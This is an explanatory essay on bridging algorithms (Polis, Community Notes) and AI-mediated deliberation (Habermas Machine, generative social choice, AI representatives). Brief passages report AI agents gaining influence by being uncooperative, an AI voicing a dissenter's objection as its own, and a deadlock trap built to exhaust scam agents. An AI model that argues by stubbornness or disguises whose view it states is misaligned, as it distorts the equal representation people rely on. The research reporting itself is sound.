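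The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, intends the metric as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority". According to its *Group Informed Consensus*, one small group united in opposition can keep a comment's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. The size of the group does not enter the calculation. To stop a handful of votes from having too much effect, Polis adds 1 to the number of people who agree and 2 to the number who voted. If only three members of B have voted on a comment and all three rejected it, Polis uses an approval rate of 1/5 instead of 0.

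The product always ranks some comment first, so it cannot cause paralysis by itself. But like max-min and Nash welfare, it can select a compromise only if somebody proposes one. Without the warning, keeping the jokes would win with a score of 0.18, against 0.085 for removing them, which 10% of A and 85% of B approve. Group A can also defeat the warning by pretending to dislike it, because keeping the jokes scores higher once fewer than 30% of A's members approve the warning.

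B's protection also depends on the clustering. Polis groups people by how they vote, not by religion or any other identity. But if five firm objectors end up in an opinion group of 50, their opposition lowers that group's approval rate by only ten percentage points. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the metric can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

### From a public vote to a chatbot's rules

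In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. The organisers kept the rules that had support across opinion groups and left out statements that divided the groups. They compiled the chosen rules into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and Anthropic trained a language model to follow it.

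That is a sensible way to find common ground, but the chatbot still has to respond when a user raises one of the divisive questions. Its answer depends on the rest of its training and on how it applies the agreed rules, neither of which the participants voted on. Leaving a question out of a constitution is like letting a case lapse on the platform, except that the default is hard to identify.

Later research has examined what a bridging score should reward. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, usually starts from groups the organisers specify, such as Israelis and Palestinians. It scores a comment by its lowest approval rate in any group, much like the max-min rule. Blair and colleagues show that this can select a different option from the product. Suppose a proposal would remove the jokes only from forums where the minority gathers, and 30 of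 the 70 people in A and all 30 in B approve.

| Option | Approval in A | Approval in B | Overall approval | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep openly | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Show behind a warning | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Remove from some forums | 43% | 100% | 60% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Polis ranks partial removal above the warning, although most of A rejects partial removal. This is because the product measures how many pairs of people from different groups both approve an option. The 70 people in A and 30 in B form 2,100 such pairs. Both people approve partial removal in 900 of them (30 supporters in A times 30 in B) and the warning in 756 (42 times 18). For a given total number of supporters, the product is therefore highest when each group supplies the same number, whereas Remesh's minimum is highest when each group supplies the same proportion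 of its members.

Blair and colleagues' main objection to both platforms is that each relies on a single division of the population, but people who agree about jokes may disagree about privacy. The researchers propose dividing participants by their opinion of each of the other comments in turn. To score the warning, an analyst would split participants into those who approved of another comment and those who disapproved, measure support for the warning in both groups, repeat this for all the other comments and average the results.

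One version, called pairwise disagreement, counts how often each pair of people who approve an option differs on other comments. The more they differ, the higher the option scores. Blair and colleagues tested their metrics on votes from French presidential elections and Polis consultations, and found the metrics much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's current method.

Averaging over comments introduces a new weakness. If one faction submits 50 versions of a comment about one quarrel, that quarrel gets 50 times the weight of a quarrel raised in a single comment. An organiser would need to merge near-duplicates before calculating the scores.

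Other researchers use AI earlier in the process. The thesis *Beyond Majority Common Ground in Human and AI Decision Systems* describes a system in which language models estimate how different groups would respond to a policy and search for rewordings that more groups might accept.

### How Community Notes scores a correction

Community Notes does not sort people into groups. It places every rater and every note on a scale that it learns from the ratings themselves. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, set out the formula:

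predicted rating = baseline + note quality + rater leniency + (note position × rater position)

A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The leniency term adjusts for raters who approve of almost everything. The last term is positive when the note and the rater are on the same side of the scale and negative when they are on opposite sides. "Quality" means the support that the other terms cannot explain, and it does not measure whether the note is true.

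Take two raters, Ana at position +1 and Ben at −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, set the baseline at 0.5 and both people's leniency at 0, and leave out the penalties that the real system adds. If both rate a note "Helpful", then:

- For Ana, 1 = 0.5 + quality + position.
- For Ben, 1 = 0.5 + quality − position.

Adding the two equations gives a quality of 0.5, and subtracting them gives a position of 0. If Ana rates a second note "Helpful" and Ben rates it "Not Helpful", the left side of Ben's equation becomes 0. The quality is then 0 and the position is 0.5, so the model attributes Ana's approval to her viewpoint.

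If 70 people shared Ana's position and rating and 30 shared Ben's, the second note's average rating would be 0.7, but its quality would still be 0. In this simplified model, quality is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.5, however many people are on each side. A note with 90% support on one side and 20% on the other scores 0.05, and one with 60% support on both sides scores 0.10.

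The formula needs many ratings from the same people. With ratings on only one note, the split between Ana and Ben could be explained equally well by their different positions or by Ana being lenient and Ben strict. The real system estimates everyone's position and leniency together from their whole rating history.

The model also penalises large values, which limits the influence of a few ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the penalty on position. The model therefore attributes ratings to people's positions whenever possible. Suppose only people at Ana's position have rated a note, and all found it helpful. With the other values held fixed, the penalties keep the note's quality at about 0.08, whether one person rated it or a thousand. A single "Helpful" rating from each side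 raises it above 0.4.

X displays a note only if its quality is high enough, and this threshold, more than the formula, gives each side something close to a veto. If X required a quality of 0.4 in the simplified model, the two sides' approval rates would have to average at least 90%, so neither could be below 80%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X chooses both the threshold and the penalties, so it influences how much divisive material gets no verdict.

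### Which divide the system bridges

The model's input doesn't label raters as left-wing or right-wing. To find out what its scale represents, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of X users in 13 countries from the members of parliament they follow. The scale closely matched each country's main political divide. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democrats fell on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the scale also reflected attitudes towards elites.

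These results support the system's central assumption, but the model has only one scale, so it can require agreement across only one divide. If left-wing and right-wing raters both like a note that most members of a religious minority find insulting, the model may treat the minority's objections as scattered "Not Helpful" ratings. Bridging would protect the minority only to the extent that its disagreement with others followed the main political divide.

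### Most notes never get a verdict

By March 2025, volunteers had written about 1.9 million notes and rated them 135 million times. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes that called a post misleading, X had displayed 11.97% and rejected 2.81%. The remaining 85.22% had no verdict.

A post may still be corrected when one of its notes gets no verdict, because several people can write notes on the same post and X may display a different one. But the share of posts that eventually displayed a note was also low, at 17.1% among posts for which at least five users had requested one.

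Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same country and period. Each period ran from a month before the vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

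X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Few people defend a scam, so raters on both sides can agree on a warning. Notes appeared far less often on posts by prominent politicians and their supporters. Among posts that had attracted notes, fewer than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign displayed one, as did at most 3% of Elon Musk's.

People may write worse notes when they are angry about politics, so the low figures for elections do not prove that X is withholding good corrections. Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes European-style regulation of content moderation, provides some evidence for this. In 2025, X began letting automated accounts write notes, though only people rate them. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 15.8% of the political notes written by AI and 5.7%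 of those written by humans. Raters who disliked an AI note were also less likely to call it argumentative or biased (21.2%, compared with 33.3% for human notes). The AI accounts may have picked easier posts to correct, but careful wording and sourcing probably help a note win support from both sides.

In early 2025, half of successful notes appeared within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being written, and within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the original post. The average delay mentioned earlier, more than 24 hours, is longer because a minority of notes take days.

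### Too few raters or too much division

X labels a note "Needs More Ratings" when too few volunteers have rated it, but also when many have rated it without the two sides agreeing. More volunteers could resolve the shortage, but not necessarily a lasting disagreement.

Of 31,464 notes written by AI, 22,499 were still marked "Needs More Ratings". Purnell classed 7,040 of these as short of ratings. By subtraction, a filter had blocked the other 15,459, or 69% of the 22,499, because their early support came mainly from one political side.

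The 69% probably overstates real division. Purnell says the filter can stop a note that has dozens of ratings and majority support, but elsewhere he describes blocked notes as ones that only one side has reviewed. Conservatives who read a note and reject it clearly disagree with it, but if none have seen it, nobody knows whether they would. The penalties in the scoring formula give the note a low score in both cases. Purnell also did not divide the 312,137 unresolved human notes in this way, so his figures do not show how much of the whole backlog comes from division.

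Purnell estimates that if the 7,040 neglected notes got enough ratings, X would display another 6,193 of them, more than doubling the number of AI notes shown. He applied each AI account's success rate among notes with a final verdict, which was 88.8% overall. But this rate leaves out every note that the polarisation filter stopped. If those count as failures, X displayed only about 26% of the AI notes that had enough ratings. At that rate, X would display about 1,800 more notes, so recruiting raters would still help, but much less than Purnell suggests.

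An episode in June 2026 shows what happens when ratings are plentiful. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts on X claimed that a vote-count update had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals 60 seconds before others, and somebody had taken a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

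*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) examines 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false, and many cited the county's official results. The US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, had also called it false. X displayed none of the 60 notes, including 13 accurate ones written by AI accounts. A tracking tool that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones classified nearly all 60 as "No Consensus".

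This single case drew attention because the system failed, so it does not show how often such failures happen. Many raters may also have come from the audience that the posts attracted. But the notes were accurate and people had rated them. They stayed off the posts because raters disagreed about a fact that anyone could check against public evidence.

### Accurate when shown, silent when it matters

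The best argument for Community Notes is the quality of the notes it displays. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti summarise earlier research in which displayed notes largely agreed with professional fact-checkers. In X's own pilot study, people who saw notes were less likely to believe or share the misleading posts. Other researchers found that users trusted notes more than warnings from expert fact-checkers, and that notes were less likely to harden people's existing views. If half the audience dismisses the fact-checker as biased, a correction that people on both sides have approved may achieve more than one from an expert.

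Expert fact-checking and bridging can also work together. Among US notes, 21.3% of those that cited professional fact-checks appeared, significantly more than average. The rate was higher for writers the model placed on the right (26.9%) than for those on the left (17.6%), perhaps because raters find a source more convincing when it is cited by someone they would expect to reject it.

But the accuracy of displayed notes reveals little about the accurate notes that X withholds. A system that corrected only obvious scams could be right every time. To measure how many helpful notes are withheld, researchers need to know which notes deserve to appear, and real data rarely show this. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulated notes and raters instead, and found that the algorithm suppresses a substantial fraction of helpful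 notes. That fraction depends on how they assumed raters behave, but the Los Angeles case suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

Whether showing no note during a bitter dispute is a flaw depends partly on what the notes are for. It is the intended result if X wants to avoid imposing one side's corrections on the other, but a serious failure if X relies on notes to correct false claims during elections. Meta's *Community Notes* guidelines set the same condition for displaying a note, and Meta's rating system builds on X's published code.

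### Notes that disappear

A displayed note can later disappear, because people can keep rating it and X recalculates its score. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X began displaying between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 13,202 of them (30.2%) later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers.

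To find out why, Chuai and colleagues examined ratings from the four hours before and after each note appeared. Display brought in new raters, and the number of ratings immediately rose by 17.3% for notes that lasted and by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared. People who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, while people who usually disagreed became more negative. These opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in that period. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings opponents gave after display, estimated helpfulness rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

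Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. The evidence for such rating is convincing, since opponents also marked down notes that cited reliable sources. The rerun without the critics' ratings is weaker evidence, because removing them will usually raise a note's score whether or not the critics are right, and a bridging system is supposed to take their ratings into account. Before display, a note may have reached mainly people who were likely to approve of it, in which case its early consensus was never very broad. The researchers accept that their data cannot distinguish sincere disagreement from a coordinated attack.

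Reversals let late objections count, but they also mean that a correction a reader sees in the morning may be gone by evening. X limits reversals by locking a note's status after 14 days, but most people have stopped looking at the post long before then.

### A few very active raters

Each side's verdict also depends on who rates, and a small, unusually partisan minority supplies most of the ratings. To test how much this matters, Nudo and colleagues removed the most active raters from the data and reran X's published algorithm. Without the ten busiest, out of roughly 1.3 million people, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) disappeared from public view, and 7,768 rejected notes lost that status.

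Removing the top 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total, had a much larger effect. Of the notes rejected either with or without them, only 69% were rejected both times.

The simulation did not compare these changes with the effect of removing the same number of ratings at random, so some of the instability may come from having less data. Removing the ten busiest people in the simulation made thousands of notes disappear, so they had been helping notes to appear as well as blocking them. Limiting how much one person can rate on X might make the results more representative but leave even more notes without a verdict.

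### Whether bridging keeps disagreement

Bridging systems record disagreement in detail. X publishes every rating, and its model estimates how much each note divides people. But to an ordinary reader, the Los Angeles posts looked as if nobody had questioned them. Polis shows participants more of the disagreement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains that they can see on a map which opinion group they belong to and which comments are typical of the others. A divisive comment may appear there even if it ranks low for consensus.

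Bridging filters disagreement out of the decision itself by selecting only options that both sides accept, so a minority view can prevent an outcome but cannot produce one. This works well when there are many options and the platform needs only one that everybody can accept. It works badly when the choice is between "keep" and "remove", or when a compromise would be wrong because one side has its facts right.

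The disputed jokes are already online, so the power to block proposals would also help the 70 more than the 30. Under the Community Notes rule, the 70 could keep the jokes up without a warning by rating every proposal "Not Helpful".

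## Deliberation with AI mediators and AI representatives

Bridging can only select a compromise that somebody has already proposed, and it treats people's approvals as fixed. Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before a decision, can produce new options and change which ones people approve of.

Suppose the platform brings its 100 stakeholders together to discuss the disputed jokes. Ten of the 70 who want to keep them had assumed that removing a joke also suspends its author, and they stop objecting to removal once they learn that it doesn't. Of the 30 who want the jokes removed, 12 mainly object to seeing them in forums where the minority gathers, and they accept a proposal to remove them only there. That leaves 60 people who think a platform should not police humour and 18 who think it should not publish such jokes anywhere. These 78 still disagree because they value different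 things, even if they understand each other perfectly well.

Political scientists call the best outcome in such a case a meta-consensus. People agree on what the dispute is about and which considerations count for which option, but not on the answer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) treats this as the goal of deliberation on questions with no correct answer. A meta-consensus also helps avoid paralysis, because a group that knows its dispute is about values, not a missing fact or option, has less reason to keep talking and can move on to a vote.

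Deliberation can take a long time. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how US patients, doctors and advocates spent 20 years reworking the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result.

### How the Habermas Machine works

In a study published in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether language models could make deliberation faster. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It acts like a mediator who meets each party in private and then proposes a text. Groups typically had five members, and each question took about 15 minutes:

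1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write a set of candidate group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show. The members then rank several statements themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
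5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system writes revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process ends after a fixed number of rounds whether or not the group agrees, so it always produces a text. The model writes its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

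The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs by majority preference. Near-copies of a statement do not split its vote, which avoids the problem that a second wording of a refusal caused under Borda. But a statement that a majority ranks above all the others always wins, so in a group of five, three members with the same favourite decide the vote. Any protection for the other two has to come from the statements the model writes and from the critiques.

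### What happened to division and dissent

The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform, and only a separate group of 200 was recruited to mirror the UK population.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by putting 439 people into 75 groups and training one member of each group to mediate, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, and this experiment had no critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer (an average of 126 words versus 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view.

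The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a 70/30 split scores 40 points. In the three main cohorts, which had 1,692 participants, this gap grew by about eight points on average, enough to turn 70/30 into 74/26. In one cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People in a comparison experiment who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, participants converged about as much as they did with the machine. The procedure may therefore matter more than whether a human or a machine writes the statement.

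In rounds that began with a disagreement, opinion moved towards the initial majority more often (29–32% of rounds) than towards the minority (20–26%). The vote counts don't show whether people who changed their position were persuaded by a good argument or gave way.

To measure how much the group statements reflected minority views, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. A weight of 0.5 would put a statement midway between the two sides, so the revisions moved the statements a third of the way to the midpoint but left them closer to the majority's opinions.

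*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this influence is an average across experiments, so it is not guaranteed to the minority in any particular group. A statement can also end up near the middle by reporting both positions or by being vague about both. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some participants endorse a statement because they see it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". In that case others can still read the dissent, whereas a vague statement would hide it.

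The researchers repeated the experiment with the 200 representative participants, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Division fell again. On five questions there was some evidence that the views of different groups moved in the same direction, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike a full citizens' assembly, these sessions had no expert testimony or fact-finding. The system does not check facts either, so a misunderstanding shared by everyone would end up in the statement.

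### Objections to aiming for agreement

Later critics have mostly questioned the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the training target, the data and the voting rule each reflect an assumption about what deliberation is for.

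*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that developers could prompt the same system to highlight areas of disagreement instead. The voting rule would still favour whichever description of the dispute the majority liked best. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests that developers could choose a rule that amplifies minority voices. It also warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If the reward model predicts someone's ranking wrongly, the vote counts preferences she does not hold.

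Flechtner objects that high rankings show that participants liked a statement, but not whether they worked through each other's reasons or the model just found wording that everyone could tolerate. The finding that people converged is slight evidence against the second explanation, since tolerable wording alone wouldn't necessarily change anyone's position. A better test would be to survey participants' reasons as well as their conclusions, before and after the discussion.

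All of these methods also depend on dissenters speaking up. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system for live group discussions in which a member who feels under pressure can privately message an AI "devil's advocate". The AI rewords the objection and presents it as its own view after about eight human turns. This protects the dissenter, but the others cannot tell that a member of the group holds the view and may find it easier to dismiss.

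### A slate of statements instead of one

A mediator that must produce a single text has to blend the views of the 70 and the 30 or choose between them. Generative social choice avoids this by producing several statements, which may contradict each other. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between a language model and a proportional rule. The model answers two kinds of query. For a generative query, it aims to write a new statement that a given number of people would rate as highly as possible. For a discriminative query, it predicts how a particular person would rate a particular statement.

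With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The process has three steps:

- The model looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
- The 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for that statement are now represented, and they leave the pool.
- The process repeats with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

Suppose the 70 people who want to keep the jokes agree completely among themselves, and so do the 30 who want to remove them. Three statements will then go to the first group and one to the second. The last will go to the ten people left over from each side, so the model has to look for a compromise between them, such as the warning.

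Fish and colleagues prove that this process satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. A slate meets the condition if one can assign people to its statements in equal numbers (give or take one) without leaving out any group of at least n/k people, where n is the number of participants and k the number of statements. A group is left out if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statement below that level. The other statement can be anything a person could write, so nobody can defeat the guarantee by keeping a good option off the list.

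The guarantee protects individuals less than it may seem to, because it is met once one member of such a group gets a good enough statement. If all 30 objectors would give the same statement the top rating, at most 19 of them can get one they rate lower, since 20 would form a neglected group. So at least 11 will get a statement they rate at the top. As with the compressed rankings described earlier, three places would be too few to guarantee the 30 anything.

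The researchers tried the process on abortion policy in August 2024. A sample of 100 US residents answered open questions and rated five example statements, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used their answers to handle both kinds of query. Its predictions of ratings it had not seen were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it predicted their order correctly 86.7% of the time.

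Three of the resulting statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 rated their assigned statement as capturing their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". These figures therefore reflect the most favorable matching of people to statements.

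The proportional rule may explain only part of this success. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements from everyone's answers, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented and three felt less than well represented. In a stricter comparison, the researchers searched for the largest group each slate neglected, meaning a group whose members all gave a statement from the other slate a certain rating and all rated their own lower. The proportional slate left out a group of five and the simply prompted one a group of nine, both well under the 20 needed to break the guarantee.

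Those five people gave the top rating to a statement that would criminalise abortion in every case. Their view has no statement of its own on the slate, and proportionality does not require one. It would require one for five people in 100 only if the slate had at least 20 statements, and few people would read that many.

In a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words in a slate instead of the number of statements. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length make the split look even. Under the new rule, a 100-word slate gives the majority 90 words and the minority ten, enough to state its dissent but hardly enough to explain it.

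The follow-up also drops the assumption that the model answers every query perfectly. As the model's errors grow, a group has to be larger, or its assigned statement has to be worse by a wider margin, before the guarantee protects it. In four tests, on drug reviews and a Polis consultation about city improvements, the method beat four simpler approaches on both satisfaction and proportionality. As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose having participants vote on each other's statements as well as the generated ones. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a neglected group.

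The process ends after a fixed number of steps, or when the remaining word budget is too small for another statement. The output can preserve the minority view in the minority's own words, but it is a description of opinion rather than a decision.

### Sending an agent to deliberate

Faster AI mediators don't save participants much time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can deliberate. The paper therefore explores AI representatives that take part on people's behalf.

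Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a large scale in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. After each round, a separate AI system revises a draft policy.

The researchers began with simulated people and asked their agents to write rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. This was the best possible result for speed, but it was of little use for studying disagreement, so the researchers switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

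The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its simulated person wanted. If the person wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 across four priorities and the group settled on 25 for each, 20 points of the budget went elsewhere, so the similarity was 80. In 5,947 discussions, they randomly varied the agents' instructions and other features. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their person's preferences as numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than giving them honestly. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those running on Mistral Large had less than the rest. Telling an agent to rely on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference.

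These effects would undermine equal representation on the platform. An objector with a polite, brief agent would have less influence than an opponent whose agent talked more and conceded less. If people discovered this, they would have a reason to make their agents stubborn. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same number of speaking turns, but they have not tested this.

In the second part of the study, 746 US participants each tried three processes on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, their own agent took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. When participants compared the three on a scale from 1 to 10, they rated joining the discussion themselves 7.6, being represented by their agent 6.9 and the single model 6.1.

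Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches the questionnaire participants completed after each process, in which satisfaction was higher than with the single model by a standardised 0.26 for agents and 0.38 for direct participation. The same calculation gives 58% for the final side-by-side comparison and 40% for ratings collected during the process. Agents and direct participation did not differ significantly on fairness.

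Every participant was the only human in the discussion, so the study shows how people feel about being represented among machines, but not how the 30 would react if the agents representing the 70 outargued theirs. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the system. People who send an agent also have less opportunity to reconsider, and participants changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part directly (by 15.4 points, compared with 13.9).

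A budget can also reflect dissent more easily than a decision to keep or remove a joke can, because a group that loses the argument can still keep 10% of the money.

### Testing language models as deliberators

When agents agree immediately, they may have resolved a disagreement or never had one. Flechtner tested which is more likely using the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), a political science measure validated on 19 citizens' assemblies and similar events.

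Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40, and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, the analyst calculates the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The DRI is 1 minus twice the average difference between these two correlations. It is high when pairs agree about policies about as much as they agree about the considerations, so a pair that disagrees about both also raises it.

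| Pair of participants | Correlation of considerations | Correlation of policy rankings | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reasons, different conclusions | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Same reasons, same conclusions | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Different reasons, same conclusions | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Agreement without shared reasoning lowers the score, but dissent does not, since the first pair scores as well as the second. However, two people with opposite and consistent views could also score 0.8 without listening to each other, so the change in score during a discussion is more informative than the score itself.

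Flechtner reports on 1,980 runs with groups of five language-model agents, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 combinations of models and settings. A third of the runs had no discussion and served as a baseline. In the others, the agents talked for two rounds. Their conversations were about as respectful and well argued as the human discussions in a European deliberative poll, scoring 2.94 on an automated scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for the poll.

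Even when the instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation, the DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. It rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It fell on two questions where values were more in dispute, Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

The agents also disagreed little to begin with. Before the discussion, the average distance between their survey answers was about 6.5, roughly a third of the 18.8 among humans. Human participants moved closer together as they talked, while the agents moved very slightly apart. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions, so their similarity is unsurprising, but the distance in groups that mixed models from different companies still averaged only about 9.5.

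In a smaller pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave each agent a set of values drawn from a cluster of real participants. This raised the initial distance to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI still did not improve. The agents' agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, but their agreement on policies did not rise. Humans' agreement on considerations rose by a similar amount (0.077), but humans also changed their policy preferences (0.104). These figures don't fully support Flechtner's description of the agents' pattern as the reverse of what humans do.

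These results count most against letting models deliberate without human input. Flechtner extends the criticism to generative social choice, arguing that models predict people's preferences poorly. That argument relies partly on a study in which 54 models answered DRI surveys without information about any particular person. Fish and colleagues tested such predictions more directly, though on only one topic, by giving their model each participant's detailed answers and comparing its predictions with real ratings.

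Agents based on real people's survey records can still reach the opposite decision from those people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated a 2017 exercise in which South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each language model tested, the researchers created 498 agents from participants' first survey and had them read summaries of both sides' arguments and debate in groups of six. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.2%. Support fell from 47.0% to 44.2% among agents running on one model, and from 69.5% to 45.0% among those running on another. Both simulations would have led to a recommendation to stop building, when the citizens wanted to continue. Debating did not consistently bring the agents closer to the real result than letting each one reason alone.

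Simulated groups may be more useful for finding options than for judging them. The thesis *Beyond Majority* searched for more acceptable wordings of a policy and found one that raised agreement among simulated groups. The simulation matched real opinion poorly even before the rewording, so the thesis treats its results as a way to screen proposals, not as a forecast. A later survey of real people found 58.1% agreement with a proposal from the project, but it did not ask a comparable group about the original wording, so it cannot show whether the rewording increased agreement.

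## Reaching a decision when disagreement remains

After a good discussion, the platform's stakeholders may still be split 70/30 over the disputed jokes. The platform could protect the minority by requiring their agreement, but then the same disagreement could block every ruling.

### Why asking again does not end a lasting dispute

Suppose five groups can each veto a proposed moderation rule, and each vetoes 20% of proposals at random. A proposal passes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the platform resubmits failed proposals, the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.67⁵, or about 14%, so about 86% of proposals pass within five attempts.

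Now suppose each group still objects to 20% of proposals, but always to the same ones. On the first vote, 33% of proposals still pass. The rest fail every time, so the total stays at 33% no matter how many times the vote is repeated.

Most real groups are neither random nor perfectly consistent. In the earlier worked example, the smaller camp said "remove" 80% of the time. If that camp had a veto and used it at the same rate, a rule to keep the jokes would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The minority could lose because the rule was resubmitted, even if no one had changed their mind. A platform that resubmits proposals should therefore look at how often a group objects over several rounds, rather than stop at the first round without a veto.

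*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes a deadlock designed to make AI-run scams waste their computing budget. Three AI agents must agree on an answer, but one accepts only a mathematical derivation, another accepts only working code, and the third rejects any agreement as premature. Every compromise breaks at least one agent's rules, so the discussion continues until an outside limit on rounds, time or computing stops it.

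### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

Many thresholds are possible between a simple majority and unanimity. The economists Buchanan and Tullock proposed a way to choose among them in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They distinguish two costs a person can expect from a collective decision. External costs come from other people's actions, including rulings that go against her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort she spends taking part.

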